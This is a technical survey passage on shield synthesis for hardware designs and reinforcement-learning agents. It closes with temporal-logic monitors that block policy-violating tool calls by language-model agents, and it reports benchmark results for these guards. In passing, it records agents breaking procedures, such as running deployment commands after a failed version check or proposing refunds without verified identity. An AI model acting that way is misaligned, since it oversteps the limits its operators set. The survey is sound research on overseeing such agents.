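An arbiter's grants cannot wait either. Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015), in *Shield Synthesis*, therefore proposed a component that reads the inputs and outputs of a hardware design and corrects a wrong output in the same step. It must meet two demands:

- Correctness: the design and the shield together satisfy the formula, even if the design alone does not.
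- Minimum interference: the shield changes the design's output only if necessary, and as little as possible.

Without the second demand, a shield could replace the design with its own controller, which would lose everything the design does well that the formula does not cover. Building a shield requires only the few critical properties, not the complete specification that full synthesis needs. A shield also works for a design that is too complex to model-check or whose source code is unavailable.

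One example is a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may pass from one road to the other only after a step with both lights red. Suppose the farm road has green and the design outputs green for both roads. The shield can either leave only the farm road green or turn both lights red. It cannot determine which of these outputs the design should have produced, so it tracks both possibilities. Turning both lights red is the better correction, because either road may then have green at the next step. If the farm road stayed green and the design next output green for the highway alone, the shield would have to intervene again.

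A k-stabilizing shield may deviate from the design for at most k consecutive steps after the design makes a violation unavoidable, and must then return control. If the design makes another mistake during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the formula but no longer limits its deviations. The traffic-light shield needs only k = 1.

For some realizable specifications, such as the two-client arbiter with the one-step deadline, no finite k is enough. Suppose that both clients request at every step and the design once proposes no grant. The shield must grant to one client, say client 1, so client 2 is now due. The design may continue with g1, g2, g1 and so on, which would be correct if client 2 had received the missing grant. The shield must then output g2, g1, g2 and so on, overriding the design at every later step because of a single mistake.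 If the shield grants to client 2 instead, the same problem occurs with a design that continues with g2, g1, g2 and so on. The problem disappears if the design can read which grant the shield issued.

Bloem and colleagues give an even smaller specification with this defect and a procedure that decides whether any finite k exists. Their construction takes time exponential in the number of states of the property's automaton, because it tracks sets of states. Building a shield for one rule of the AMBA bus arbiter took a fraction of a second. Combinations of rules with 15 and 18 automaton states took 65 and 242 seconds, and three other combinations did not finish within an hour.

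### From a safety game to a list of allowed actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and learns from numerical rewards. Their construction has five steps:

1. Translate the safety formula into a deterministic automaton that enters an error state when the trace violates the formula.
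2. Write an abstraction of the environment, a second automaton that accepts every sequence of observations and actions that can really occur. It needs no probabilities and can omit whatever is irrelevant to safety.
3. Combine the two automata into a safety game. The environment picks an observation, the agent picks an action, and the agent loses if the formula's automaton reaches its error state while the environment is still behaving as the abstraction allows.
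4. Compute the winning region W.
5. In game state s, after observation x, allow the actions {a : δ(s, x, a) ∈ W}, where δ gives the next game state.

One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. When the valve is open, between one and two litres flow in per second, and between zero and one litre flows out. The valve must keep its setting for three seconds after every change. The game has 602 states. Its solution forbids the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add six litres and bring the level to 100. It also forbids closing the valve below four litres, because three seconds of outflow could empty the tank. These two limits are not in the formula but are calculated by solving the game.

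For the two-client arbiter, the abstraction has nothing to exclude, since any requests may arrive at any time. The game is therefore the one solved earlier, whose states are the sets of due clients, and the fifth step gives this shield:

| Due clients | No requests | r1 | r2 | r1 and r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | none, g1 or g2 | none, g1 or g2 | none, g1 or g2 | g1 or g2 |
| {1} | g1 | g1 | g1 | g1 |
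| {2} | g2 | g2 | g2 | g2 |

The agent can choose any single grant, or none, until a client is due or both clients request at once. On the faulty trace from the first section, the shield would change one output. At step 2, client 1 requests and gets nothing, which the table allows. At step 3, the agent again proposes no grant, but the state is now {1}, so the shield outputs g1.

This shield interferes as little as possible given its abstraction and the observations so far. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that for every action it blocks, there is an environment consistent with both in which that action would lead to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent did later. If the real environment is safer, a more detailed abstraction would let the shield block fewer actions.

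### Before or after the agent chooses

The same table supports two arrangements. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions and the agent chooses from it. In post-shielding, the agent chooses first and the shield replaces the action if it is not on the list.

Pre-shielding lets the agent make the final choice from a list of allowed actions, so it can pick the one with the highest expected reward. The learning algorithm must be able to accept such a list, though. According to the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, versions of several common algorithms can do this, but adding the feature to others can be hard.

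Post-shielding works with any agent, including one that is already trained and cannot be inspected. However, the action the shield substitutes may be a poor choice for the task. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank several actions so that the shield can take the first safe one.

When the shield replaces an action during training, the learning algorithm also has to decide which action to credit. If the arbiter's agent proposes no grant and the shield issues g1, the reward that follows results from g1. The algorithm can record that reward for g1 and penalize the proposed action, or it can record the same reward for both. Sharing the reward doesn't discourage the agent from proposing unsafe actions. Even a penalty doesn't guarantee that it will stop, so the shield has to remain in place after training.

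A learning algorithm that is sure to converge without a shield also converges with one if the shield's corrections follow a fixed rule and the agent can observe the shield's state. An agent that could not see which client was due, for example, could not tell why the same proposal sometimes took effect and sometimes did not.

### Why blocking actions does not secure liveness

Suppose the arbiter's specification has no deadline and requires only mutual exclusion and an eventual grant for every request. Every state without a double grant is then winning, because a later grant can still satisfy the formula however long client 1 has waited. A shield that only keeps play inside the winning region therefore blocks only double grants. The agent can still refuse client 1 at every step, which violates the formula even though no single refusal does.

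The simplest remedy is a deadline, which turns the requirement into a safety property. Bloem and colleagues did this for several common specification patterns. For "p eventually happens" with a limit of 256 steps, their tool built a shield in 33 seconds. For the requirement that p follow q before r occurs, a limit of only 16 steps took 377 seconds. A deadline also lets the agent delay until the last step.

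A shield can instead change how likely the agent is to make progress. Suppose that at each step while client 1 is waiting, the shield overrides the agent with probability 0.05 and issues g1. The probability that client 1 waits forever is then zero, and the probability that it waits more than 100 steps is about 0.6 per cent. Traces on which it waits forever still exist, so this guarantee is weaker than the usual LTL requirement that every trace satisfy the formula.

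*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for all LTL properties and some that LTL cannot express. It uses strategy templates, which describe a family of winning strategies by marking the moves the system must avoid and the places where it must keep making progress. The agent gives each action a probability, and the shield shifts some of that probability towards actions that make progress, taking the history of the run into account. A parameter γ sets the strength of the shift, and an operator can change it during the run. A robot might use a high γ to reach its charging station when its battery is nearly empty and a low γ at other times. If every winning state is reachable from every other, a small enough γ keeps the average reward as close as desired to what the agent would earn without the shield.

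Shields can also enforce the recurring goals of a GR(1) specification. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield of this kind that adapts during operation. The shield is designed to keep the goals achievable and weakens them only when necessary.

### Shields that accept some risk

The safety shields described so far don't distinguish between unlikely accidents and certain ones. A delivery drone in gusty wind may have no action that rules out every collision, in which case the winning region is empty. Probabilistic shields use a Markov decision process (MDP), which gives the probability of each next state after each action.

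Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Let val(a) be the smallest achievable probability of a violation after action a, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows a if

δ · val(a) ≤ min over all actions b of val(b),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain. With δ = 0, the shield blocks nothing. If three actions carry risks of 0.01, 0.015 and 0.05, then δ = 0.5 allows the first two and δ = 0.2 allows all three.

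The safest action always passes this test, so the agent always has at least one action available. But the threshold depends on how risky that safest action is. If its risk is 0.6, δ = 0.5 allows every action, however dangerous. If its risk is zero, any positive δ blocks every action that carries any risk. Jansen and colleagues computed the risks on a model without the rewards. In their experiments, leaving out the rewards made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one.

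The alternative is an absolute limit, such as a risk of at most ε within the next h steps. The horizon is finite because even a small risk at every step becomes a near certainty over a long enough run. Some states may have no action within the limit, so the shield needs a fallback. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) then allows the actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one.

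Neither test limits the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model that amounts to three hazards in a row. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe route or a risky one with a 0.1 chance of an accident. The third has an unavoidable risk of 0.1. One risky choice gives a total risk of 1 − 0.9², or 0.19, and two give 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. Suppose the limit is 0.2. A shield without memory allows the risky route at the first hazard, because the agent can still take the safe route at the second. It then allows the risky route at the second hazard too, because it does not account for the risk already taken, so an agent that takes both risky routes exceeds the limit.

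Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is a model for which no shield, even one with memory, can both enforce the limit and leave every safe agent alone. In an example like theirs, the limit is 0.5 and chance sends the agent left or right with equal probability. On each side, the agent can choose safety or a certain accident. An agent that chooses the accident on only one side, whether left or right, meets the limit, but one that chooses it on both sides always has an accident. Each run takes only one side, so the shield can't observe what the agent would do on the other. A shield that allows the accident on both sides therefore fails to enforce the limit, and one that forbids it on either side interferes with a safe agent.

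They therefore propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the branches it did not take, so it never blocks a safe agent but may fail to enforce the limit. A pessimistic shield assumes the opposite and enforces the limit, but in their experiments it allowed no more than an absolute shield. Saturated shields lie between these two. They enforce the limit and could not allow any further agent without breaking it. At the fork, one saturated shield permits the accident only on the left and another only on the right.

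Another solution is to make the agent declare how it will use its allowed risk. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a safety level to each state, which is a budget for the remaining risk. With a budget of 0.2 at the first of the three hazards, the risky route uses 0.1 and leaves an agent that survives with at most 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. The second risky route would need 0.19, so the shield forbids it. At the fork, the agent has to divide its budget between left and right before it learns which way it will go, which gives the shield the information it lacked about the other branch.

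These calculations need the correct probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each exact probability distribution with a set of possible ones and computes the risk for the worst one. The limit then holds for every distribution in the set, but the shield is stricter.

### Shields computed during operation

A shield computed in advance needs an entry for every state the system might reach. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, though real applications may have far more. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) avoids most of this work by analysing only the decisions the agent may soon face. While the agent carries out one action, the shield computes the short-term risk of each action in the states where the agent may next have to choose. This works for a warehouse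 robot that takes several seconds to cross a corridor, but not for a circuit that must respond within a clock cycle.

Heck and colleagues instead use runs in operation to learn which risks an agent tries to take. Their online shield begins by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, it adds the blocked choices that keep the worst-case total below the limit. It must not add them during a run. At the fork, a shield that did would permit the accident on the left in runs that go left and on the right in runs that go right, so every run would end in an accident.

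### When the shield cannot see everything

A shield with incomplete observations can track the set of states the system might be in, called the belief support. It updates this set after each action and observation. It allows an action only if the resulting set is still winning, meaning that one strategy works for every state in it.

Suppose the arbiter's shield cannot observe client 2's requests. After any step without g2, client 2 may be due a grant, so the shield must ensure g2 at the next step. It still guarantees the deadline, but it has to issue many unnecessary grants. If it cannot observe client 1's requests either, the only behavior left is to alternate g1 and g2 forever, like the machine from the first section that ignores its inputs.

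The update needs only the possible transitions, not their probabilities. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) proves that this is enough even when the agent must also reach a goal with probability one, because if two probability distributions over states have the same support, either both are winning or neither is. With n states there can be up to 2^n − 1 belief supports, so *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) looks for a large part of the winning region instead of all of it. The resulting shield is safe but blocks some actions unnecessarily. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) uses smaller sub-shields, which limit how many states a belief support can contain.

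### What the guarantee requires

An absolute shield guarantees that every trace satisfies the safety formula, under four conditions:

- The game starts in the winning region.
- The abstraction includes everything the real environment can do.
- The shield's observations are correct. Under partial observation, its set of possible states must always contain the true one.
- Every action passes through the shield, and the system executes exactly what the shield emits, on time.

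The proof is a short induction. The game starts in W, every allowed action keeps it in W whatever the environment does, and W contains no forbidden state. The shield always has an action to allow, because otherwise the state would not be in W. The argument holds for any agent, including an untrained, faulty or malicious one.

As in model checking, the guarantee holds only if the abstraction includes everything the real system can do. Extra behavior in the abstraction just makes the shield stricter. If the tank's valve could let in three litres per second, more than the abstraction allows, opening it at 93 litres could cause an overflow. In the game used by Alshiekh and colleagues, the agent wins once an observation contradicts the abstraction, so their shield blocks nothing from then on.

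A probabilistic shield also needs correct probabilities, or a set that contains them. Any limit it places on total risk applies across many runs and does not rule out an accident in a particular run.

The starting condition is not always met. The three-client arbiter with the one-step deadline has an empty winning region, so it has no shield. A system can also be switched on in a losing state, such as when a car is already too close to a cliff to stop. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends defining a fallback for such states, for example braking, landing or taking the least dangerous action available.

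## What have experiments with shielded learning agents shown?

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Over many attempts, called episodes, it adjusts its policy (its rule for picking actions) to collect more reward.

In most experiments, shielded agents learned at least as fast as unshielded ones and broke far fewer rules. But agents trained with a shield often behaved worse after it was removed, and violations returned when the shield relied on a learned model or a short look-ahead.

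### The water tank and other early tasks

Alshiekh and colleagues tried their shields on four kinds of task. In the water-tank task, the agent controls the inflow valve and tries to save heating energy, which depends on the water level in a way it has to discover. The specification, which the previous section gave in words, is:

```
   G(level > 0)  ∧  G(level < 100)
∧  G((open ∧ X close)  →  X X close ∧ X X X close)
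∧  G((close ∧ X open)  →  X X open ∧ X X X open)
```

The last two lines express the three-second rule for the valve. Two standard learning algorithms found the best policy both with and without the shield, but much sooner with it.

In a second task, a simulated car learned to drive round a block. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one and learned faster. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and left the score unchanged. In the tasks with reported computation times, computing a shield took about two seconds or less.

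In the fourth kind of task, a robot in a grid world, shielding reduced the reward in one case. The agent could rank up to three actions for the shield to choose from. On the larger grid, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the shortest route, while the other shielded agents settled on a worse one. On the smaller grid, however, an agent with a large penalty for violations instead of a shield also failed to reach the maximum reward.

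### Does shielding slow or speed learning?

Jansen and colleagues tested their probabilistic shields on Pac-Man, where the agent collects dots in a maze while ghosts try to catch it. The shield estimated the risk of being caught within ten steps. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
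| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

With three or four ghosts, a ten-step look-ahead was too short to keep the agent from being encircled. The shield was also active during the scored episodes, so the scores reflect both what the agent had learned and the shield's interventions. In a warehouse task, shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised a forklift's average score from −186 to 420 and its success rate from 16 to 71 per cent.

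Newer experiments with neural networks had similar results. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds with PPO, a widely used deep-learning algorithm. In one world, the agent could slip into lava. Agents with shields set to risk thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high reward early in training and fell in only a few times, whereas the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling in. In another world, an adversary chased the agent. The unshielded agent never learned to escape, so it seldom reached its goal, while the shielded agent could concentrate on the goal because the shield ruled out moves that would get it caught.

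How much a shield speeds up learning depends on how hard safety is to learn. When accidents end most episodes, as in Pac-Man, a shield gives the agent more time to discover rewards. The gain is smaller when accidents are rare or the shield is very strict, and blocking actions can keep the agent from finding good routes.

### How a shield spends the permitted risk

Two shields with the same safety threshold can lead to quite different rewards. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) trained two policies at once, one to earn reward and a backup to minimise the probability of a violation. Their shield checks the risk of taking the proposed action and then following the backup for the rest of the run. If this risk is below the threshold ε_t for that step, the shield allows the action; otherwise, the backup acts. The thresholds for all steps sum to at most ε, the permitted risk for the whole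 run.

They compared this method with ProbShield, the risk-budget method from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Both shields had exact models of their environments.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safety | ProbShield: reward | ProbShield: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 0.978 |
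| Colour bomb | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

The two results below the required level are within the reported error. In media streaming, RECREG earned more reward but also took more risk. In the other three tasks, it was safer and earned more reward. In theory, ProbShield still allows the best safe policy, but its agent must also learn how to divide the remaining risk among all possible next states, which makes learning harder.

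Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG with seven other methods, most of which penalise violations or limit them on average. Over ten random seeds per task, RECREG reached the required safety in almost every case. The others were less consistent, and those that met the requirement often earned less reward. One of the seven, Recovery RL, also has a backup policy, but it judges an action by assuming that the agent will keep using its current mixture of task and backup policies. It can therefore block an action after which the backup policy alone could have kept the agent safe.

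Their theorem on total risk needs a correction. It assumes that the backup policy alone would keep the risk below ε and concludes that the shielded agent does too. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a run has three steps, each with a threshold of about 0.067. At the first step, the only available action carries a risk of 0.19, so even the backup must take it. At each of the next two, the backup would choose a safe action, but the shield also lets the agent choose one with a risk of 0.06. If the agent takes both risks, the total is 1 − 0.81 × 0.94², or about 0.28. In general the argument bounds the risk only by 2ε, unless the backup's initial risk counts towards the same budget.

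### Learning the model as well

Most real environments have no exact model. RECREG can estimate the transition probabilities from experience, but its guarantee then requires the agent to try each action in each state (H/ε′)² · |S| times, ignoring constants and a logarithm. Here H is the number of steps the shield looks ahead, ε′ is the error it can tolerate and |S| is the number of states. With H = 10, ε′ = 0.01 and 1,000 states, that comes to a billion tries of each action in each state. Some of those actions are dangerous, so an agent with no prior knowledge may have to cause accidents to learn where they happen. In the experiments, RECREG fell short of the required safety mainly in the larger state spaces, where estimation and exploration were harder.

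The same conflict arises in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, because a shield that improves with new data also has to let the agent explore beyond the actions the shield currently allows. The worst-case shields in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* kept agents safe in unknown environments, and the agents' rewards recovered with more samples.

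*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) describes shields for systems in which only a few physical quantities are unknown. The shields use measurements to narrow down these quantities during a run. In one case study, better measurements reduced the shield's estimate of a vehicle's braking distance. The shielded agents always remained safe, while the unshielded ones reached unsafe states during training and, in all but one environment, afterwards too.

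For tasks with camera images, the model itself can be a neural network. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) used one such "world model", DreamerV2, to simulate what might follow an action, and switched to a backup policy when it predicted a violation. Goodall and Belardinelli did the same with the newer DreamerV3 and two formulas for Seaquest:

```
G((surface ∧ X ¬surface) → G(surface → diver)) ∧ G ¬out_of_oxygen ∧ G ¬hit
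G(diver → F≤30 surface)
```

The first formula is meant to require that the submarine never run out of oxygen or be hit, and that once it leaves the surface, it return only with a rescued diver. The second requires it to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Over five random seeds, RECREG earned more reward than the earlier world-model shield and a penalty-based method, and it had a low violation rate for both formulas. Unconstrained DreamerV3 also seldom violated the first formula, because good play mostly satisfies it.

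RECREG's low violation rate is still a weaker result than that of the Seaquest experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, which had no violations. Their shield read oxygen, depth and divers directly from the simulator, while RECREG had to predict violations from pixels. RECREG's theoretical guarantees hold only if its world model is accurate enough.

The first formula also has an error as printed. Since G includes the present step, a submarine that starts at the surface without a diver violates the formula on its first dive. Replacing the inner G with X G would fix this. The low violation rates suggest that the experiments used the intended version.

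### Several agents

A central shield can check the combined action of several robots, but robots that cannot communicate need separate shields. Suppose two robots meet at a doorway wide enough for one. Either can safely go while the other waits, but their separate lists of allowed actions cannot both include "go", because the robots might choose it together. One robot must therefore always wait. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this makes separate shields stricter than a central one. Its method lets the agents learn which of several pre-checked agreements to follow, so they can pick the one that suits the task.

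Stricter shields do not always hurt performance much. In *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026), the better of two shield designs eliminated collisions, and agents still reached their targets at a high rate. Shielding preserved or improved task performance across the test environments, though some agents had trouble finding narrow paths to their targets.

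### When convergence guarantees survive

A shield that replaces actions by a fixed rule preserves a learning algorithm's convergence if the agent can observe the shield's state. Alshiekh and colleagues prove this by treating the environment and the shield as one larger Markov decision process, whose states pair an environment state with a shield state. For a safety requirement such as "never touch a wall", the agent may not need to observe the shield's state, because the current observation may already contain all the information the shield needs.

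What the algorithm finds is the best policy that the shield permits, which may earn less than the best policy overall.

If the shield also learns, the larger process keeps changing and this argument no longer works. Goodall and Belardinelli prove convergence here under further conditions. Any excessive risk must show up within some fixed number of steps, the estimates of the backup policy must settle, and rewards must not be negative. The last condition matters because the algorithm gives blocked actions a value of zero. If every reward were negative, zero would be the highest value and the agent would keep proposing blocked actions. The rewards in the media-streaming task would have to be shifted upwards for the theorem to apply.

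These proofs assume that the algorithm stores a separate value for each state and action. Neural networks share parameters between states and often have no convergence guarantee even without a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) offers a guarantee for deep learning by smoothly adjusting action probabilities instead of rejecting actions outright, as ordinary shields do.

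### What happens when the shield is removed

*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* reports the clearest test, a game in which two snakes compete for apples and the learning snake must avoid collisions. After 270,000 training episodes, each agent played 1,000 games with a shield and 1,000 without. All agents did about equally well with the shield, but without it, the agent that had trained unshielded outperformed every agent that had trained with one.

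Some of the shielded agents had even received a reward of −100 for every blocked action. The paper's suggested explanation is that this penalty was for moves that could lead to a collision later, whereas the unshielded agent was penalized for the collisions themselves.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* also found that when a shield is suddenly switched off, agents turn out to have relied on it too heavily. It proposes gradually lowering the probability that the shield is applied, so that the agent experiences some of the bad outcomes, which makes sense only if those outcomes are tolerable. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says that a shield may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy. But an optimal policy maximises reward and need not be safe, and the snake results are a good reason to keep the shield.

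Training without a shield does not reliably produce safe agents. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) checked seven trained agents against 43 safety properties, running each game from 30 starting states. The agent satisfied the property on every run in only 72 of the 301 agent-property combinations. For 24 of the properties, none of the seven agents did so. One of these was a simple requirement to stop firing a gun before it overheated.

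Adding a shield that tried out the next five steps in the game emulator stopped two agents, without further training, from violating the properties that depend only on recent actions. But one agent still failed 26 of the 43 properties on every run, and the other failed 21. In a bowling game, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw, too late for a five-step look-ahead to detect. The shielded agents earned only slightly more reward, which may be why ordinary training had not taught them to avoid violations.

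### How time and memory grow

The number of states grows exponentially with the number of moving objects. In Pac-Man, each extra ghost multiplies it by the number of positions in the maze. Jansen and colleagues reduced the model of one maze from about 10^50 states to 10^12 by leaving out the dots. They then analysed each decision separately, on pieces of about a million states, and treated the ghosts as independent. The analysis took about ten minutes on one processor core for the smallest maze and five and a half hours for the largest. Memory was not a problem, because the computer never had to hold the whole model.

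Deadlines also add states. The automaton for the 30-step rule in Seaquest has 31 states, so combining it with an explicit model can make the model up to 31 times as large. Uncertain perception can cause even more growth, because the shield in *Conformal Safety Shielding* needs an entry for each set of states that the agent might be in. Ten possible classes already give 1,023 such sets, but computing entries only for the sets that occur avoids most of this work.

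A look-ahead shield stores no table, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. With the 18 actions of an Atari console, there are almost 1.9 million possible five-step sequences. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues reduce the typical running time by testing the agent's chosen action first and searching for alternatives only if it leads to a violation.

### Specifications with numbers

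The water-tank shield divides the water level into one-litre intervals, and someone has to choose that division. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, build shields directly from formulas that compare numbers. In one of their examples, the environment chooses an integer x at each step and the agent responds with an integer y:

G((x < 10 → X(y > 9)) ∧ (x ≥ 10 → y ≤ x)).

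Suppose x is 5 at one step and 10 at the next. At the second step, y must be greater than 9 because of the earlier input and at most 10 because of the current one. If the agent proposes 11, the shield replaces it with 10, the only legal value. When several values are legal, the shield can pick the one closest to the agent's proposal.

The construction first replaces comparisons with true-or-false propositions, as in synthesis modulo theories. The shield can then follow a single controller or allow every move in the winning region. A single controller is faster to compute, but a shield that follows it overrides some safe outputs only because they make different comparisons true than the controller's output does.

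A newer method for real-valued shields took 0.16 milliseconds on average to compute a numerical output, compared with 0.56 milliseconds for an earlier method, on 13 specifications taken from the earlier work. The comparison measured only the shields' speed, not their effect on an agent's learning.

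## Can temporal-logic monitors constrain language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, for example to search a database, send an email or issue a refund. A program between the model and its tools can check calls against a temporal-logic policy and block any that violate it. This works well for policies about the order of calls, but less well when a policy depends on what a message means, and it cannot stop harm that involves no tool call.

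### From tool calls to a trace

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Agent-C that treats each tool call as one event in a trace. For each event, Agent-C records the tool's name, its arguments, relevant facts from the tools' data just before the call, and the output. A labelling step then determines which atomic propositions are true of the event.

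The policy "no refund before the customer's identity is verified" needs two propositions. Let refund be true when the agent proposes a refund, and let verified be true when an identity check has returned a match. In past-time LTL, the policy is

G(refund → O verified),

where O, read "once", means "now or at some earlier step". O verified is short for true S verified, so the monitor needs only one stored bit, v, which starts as false:

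```
when an identity check returns a match:   v := true
when the agent proposes a refund:         if not v then block the call
```

| Step | Compliant run | v | Violating run | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | identity check, no match | false | identity check, no match | false |
| 1 | identity check, match | true | look up refund rules | false |
| 2 | look up refund rules | true | propose refund: blocked | false |
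| 3 | propose refund: allowed | true | | |

The agent in the violating run called the identity check, but the check failed, so whether the run counts as a violation depends on how verified is defined. The run would satisfy a similar refund policy from Xiao and colleagues, ¬refund W check, because check becomes true as soon as the agent calls the checking tool, whatever the tool returns.

Neither formula specifies which customer the agent verified, so an agent could verify one customer, refund another and still comply. A real policy therefore needs the first-order form ∀c. G(refund(c) → O verified(c)). Ferrando tested a similar mistake in a workflow that requires approval before sending an incident report. Monitors that matched approvals to incidents blocked all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Monitors that did not compare incident numbers allowed a report on one incident after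 an approval for another.

If a blocked call stays in the monitored trace, the formula is false from then on, and a gate that blocks on every "false" verdict would refuse all later calls. Ferrando judges each new request by what has taken effect and records the blocked attempt in a separate log. Xiao and colleagues delete the rejected call from the monitored trace. With either method, the agent in the violating run can still verify the customer and try again.

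### Checking calls as the model writes them

Agent-C intervenes while the model is generating a tool call. Developers write policies with operators such as Before and After, and an SMT solver checks whether the trace could still satisfy the policies after the proposed call. If it could not, Agent-C discards the call and makes the model generate another. Intervening during generation requires token probabilities, which commercial models do not expose, so Agent-C has to prompt those models again from the beginning, which uses more tokens.

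Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a second language model plays a shop or airline customer. The table gives average percentages for the 115 shop tasks. DynaGuard is a language model that checks each call against the written policy, and AgentSpec is a rule system from 2025.

| Model | Guard | Runs that followed the policy | Tasks completed within the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
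| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 77.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1 | 37.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100 | 53.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0 | 76.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100 | 80.5 |
| GPT-5 | none | 91.9 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 100 | 73.6 |

Agent-C's design guarantees the scores of 100 as long as the formal policies match the written ones, so the last column is more informative. It counts only runs that finished the task and followed the policy. An unguarded agent gets no credit for finishing a task if it broke a rule, so the gains do not show that Agent-C helps agents finish more tasks overall. On the airline tasks with Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec did slightly better than Agent-C, 38.7 to 35.8 per cent. Across both sets of tasks, Agent-C raised that model's average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

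### One solver query per rule

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) enforces the written rules that come with "skills", reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools for agents. A language model translates the rules into a few fixed forms, such as precedence, response and absence. A rule can also require two events to share a value. In the paper's main example, a program for a self-driving car estimates the camera's motion, and no later step may use that estimate until a validation step has checked it. In one recorded run, only the final output was validated, and it passed although the program had built it on an unchecked estimate.

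VIGIL combines each rule with the facts of the trace in one solver query. If a rule contradicts the facts, the solver also identifies the event responsible. The test set had 152 recorded runs. In the table, Progent is a permission system for individual tool calls, and the judge is a language model that reads the whole trace.

| System | Violating runs caught, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 harmless runs |
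|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language-model judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL took 4.38 seconds per run on average. Translating the rules took 4.05 seconds of that and running the solver took 0.27, so storing the translations would remove most of the delay.

Li and colleagues also ran skills from companies such as NVIDIA and Databricks, with harmless substitutes for the external programs. VIGIL raised 44 alerts in 216 runs, and 34 of them were real violations. In one violation, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if a command-line program was missing or out of date. The version check did not confirm a suitable version, but the agent went on to run the deployment commands.

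### Contracts

In ContrAgent, a system by Xiao and colleagues, each policy is an LTLf contract with an assumption and a guarantee. ContrAgent rejects any event that permanently violates either part. It also sends the model a message that explains the rejection and may name a required next step, such as calling the policy check first.

The evaluation used Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains. The agent should complete the benchmark's permitted tasks but not its forbidden ones.

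| Guard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Second language model as judge | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker version of Gemini, the prompt blocked 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. SOPBench suits ContrAgent because the benchmark's procedures are already sets of conditions that a program can check. Two of the three authors are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

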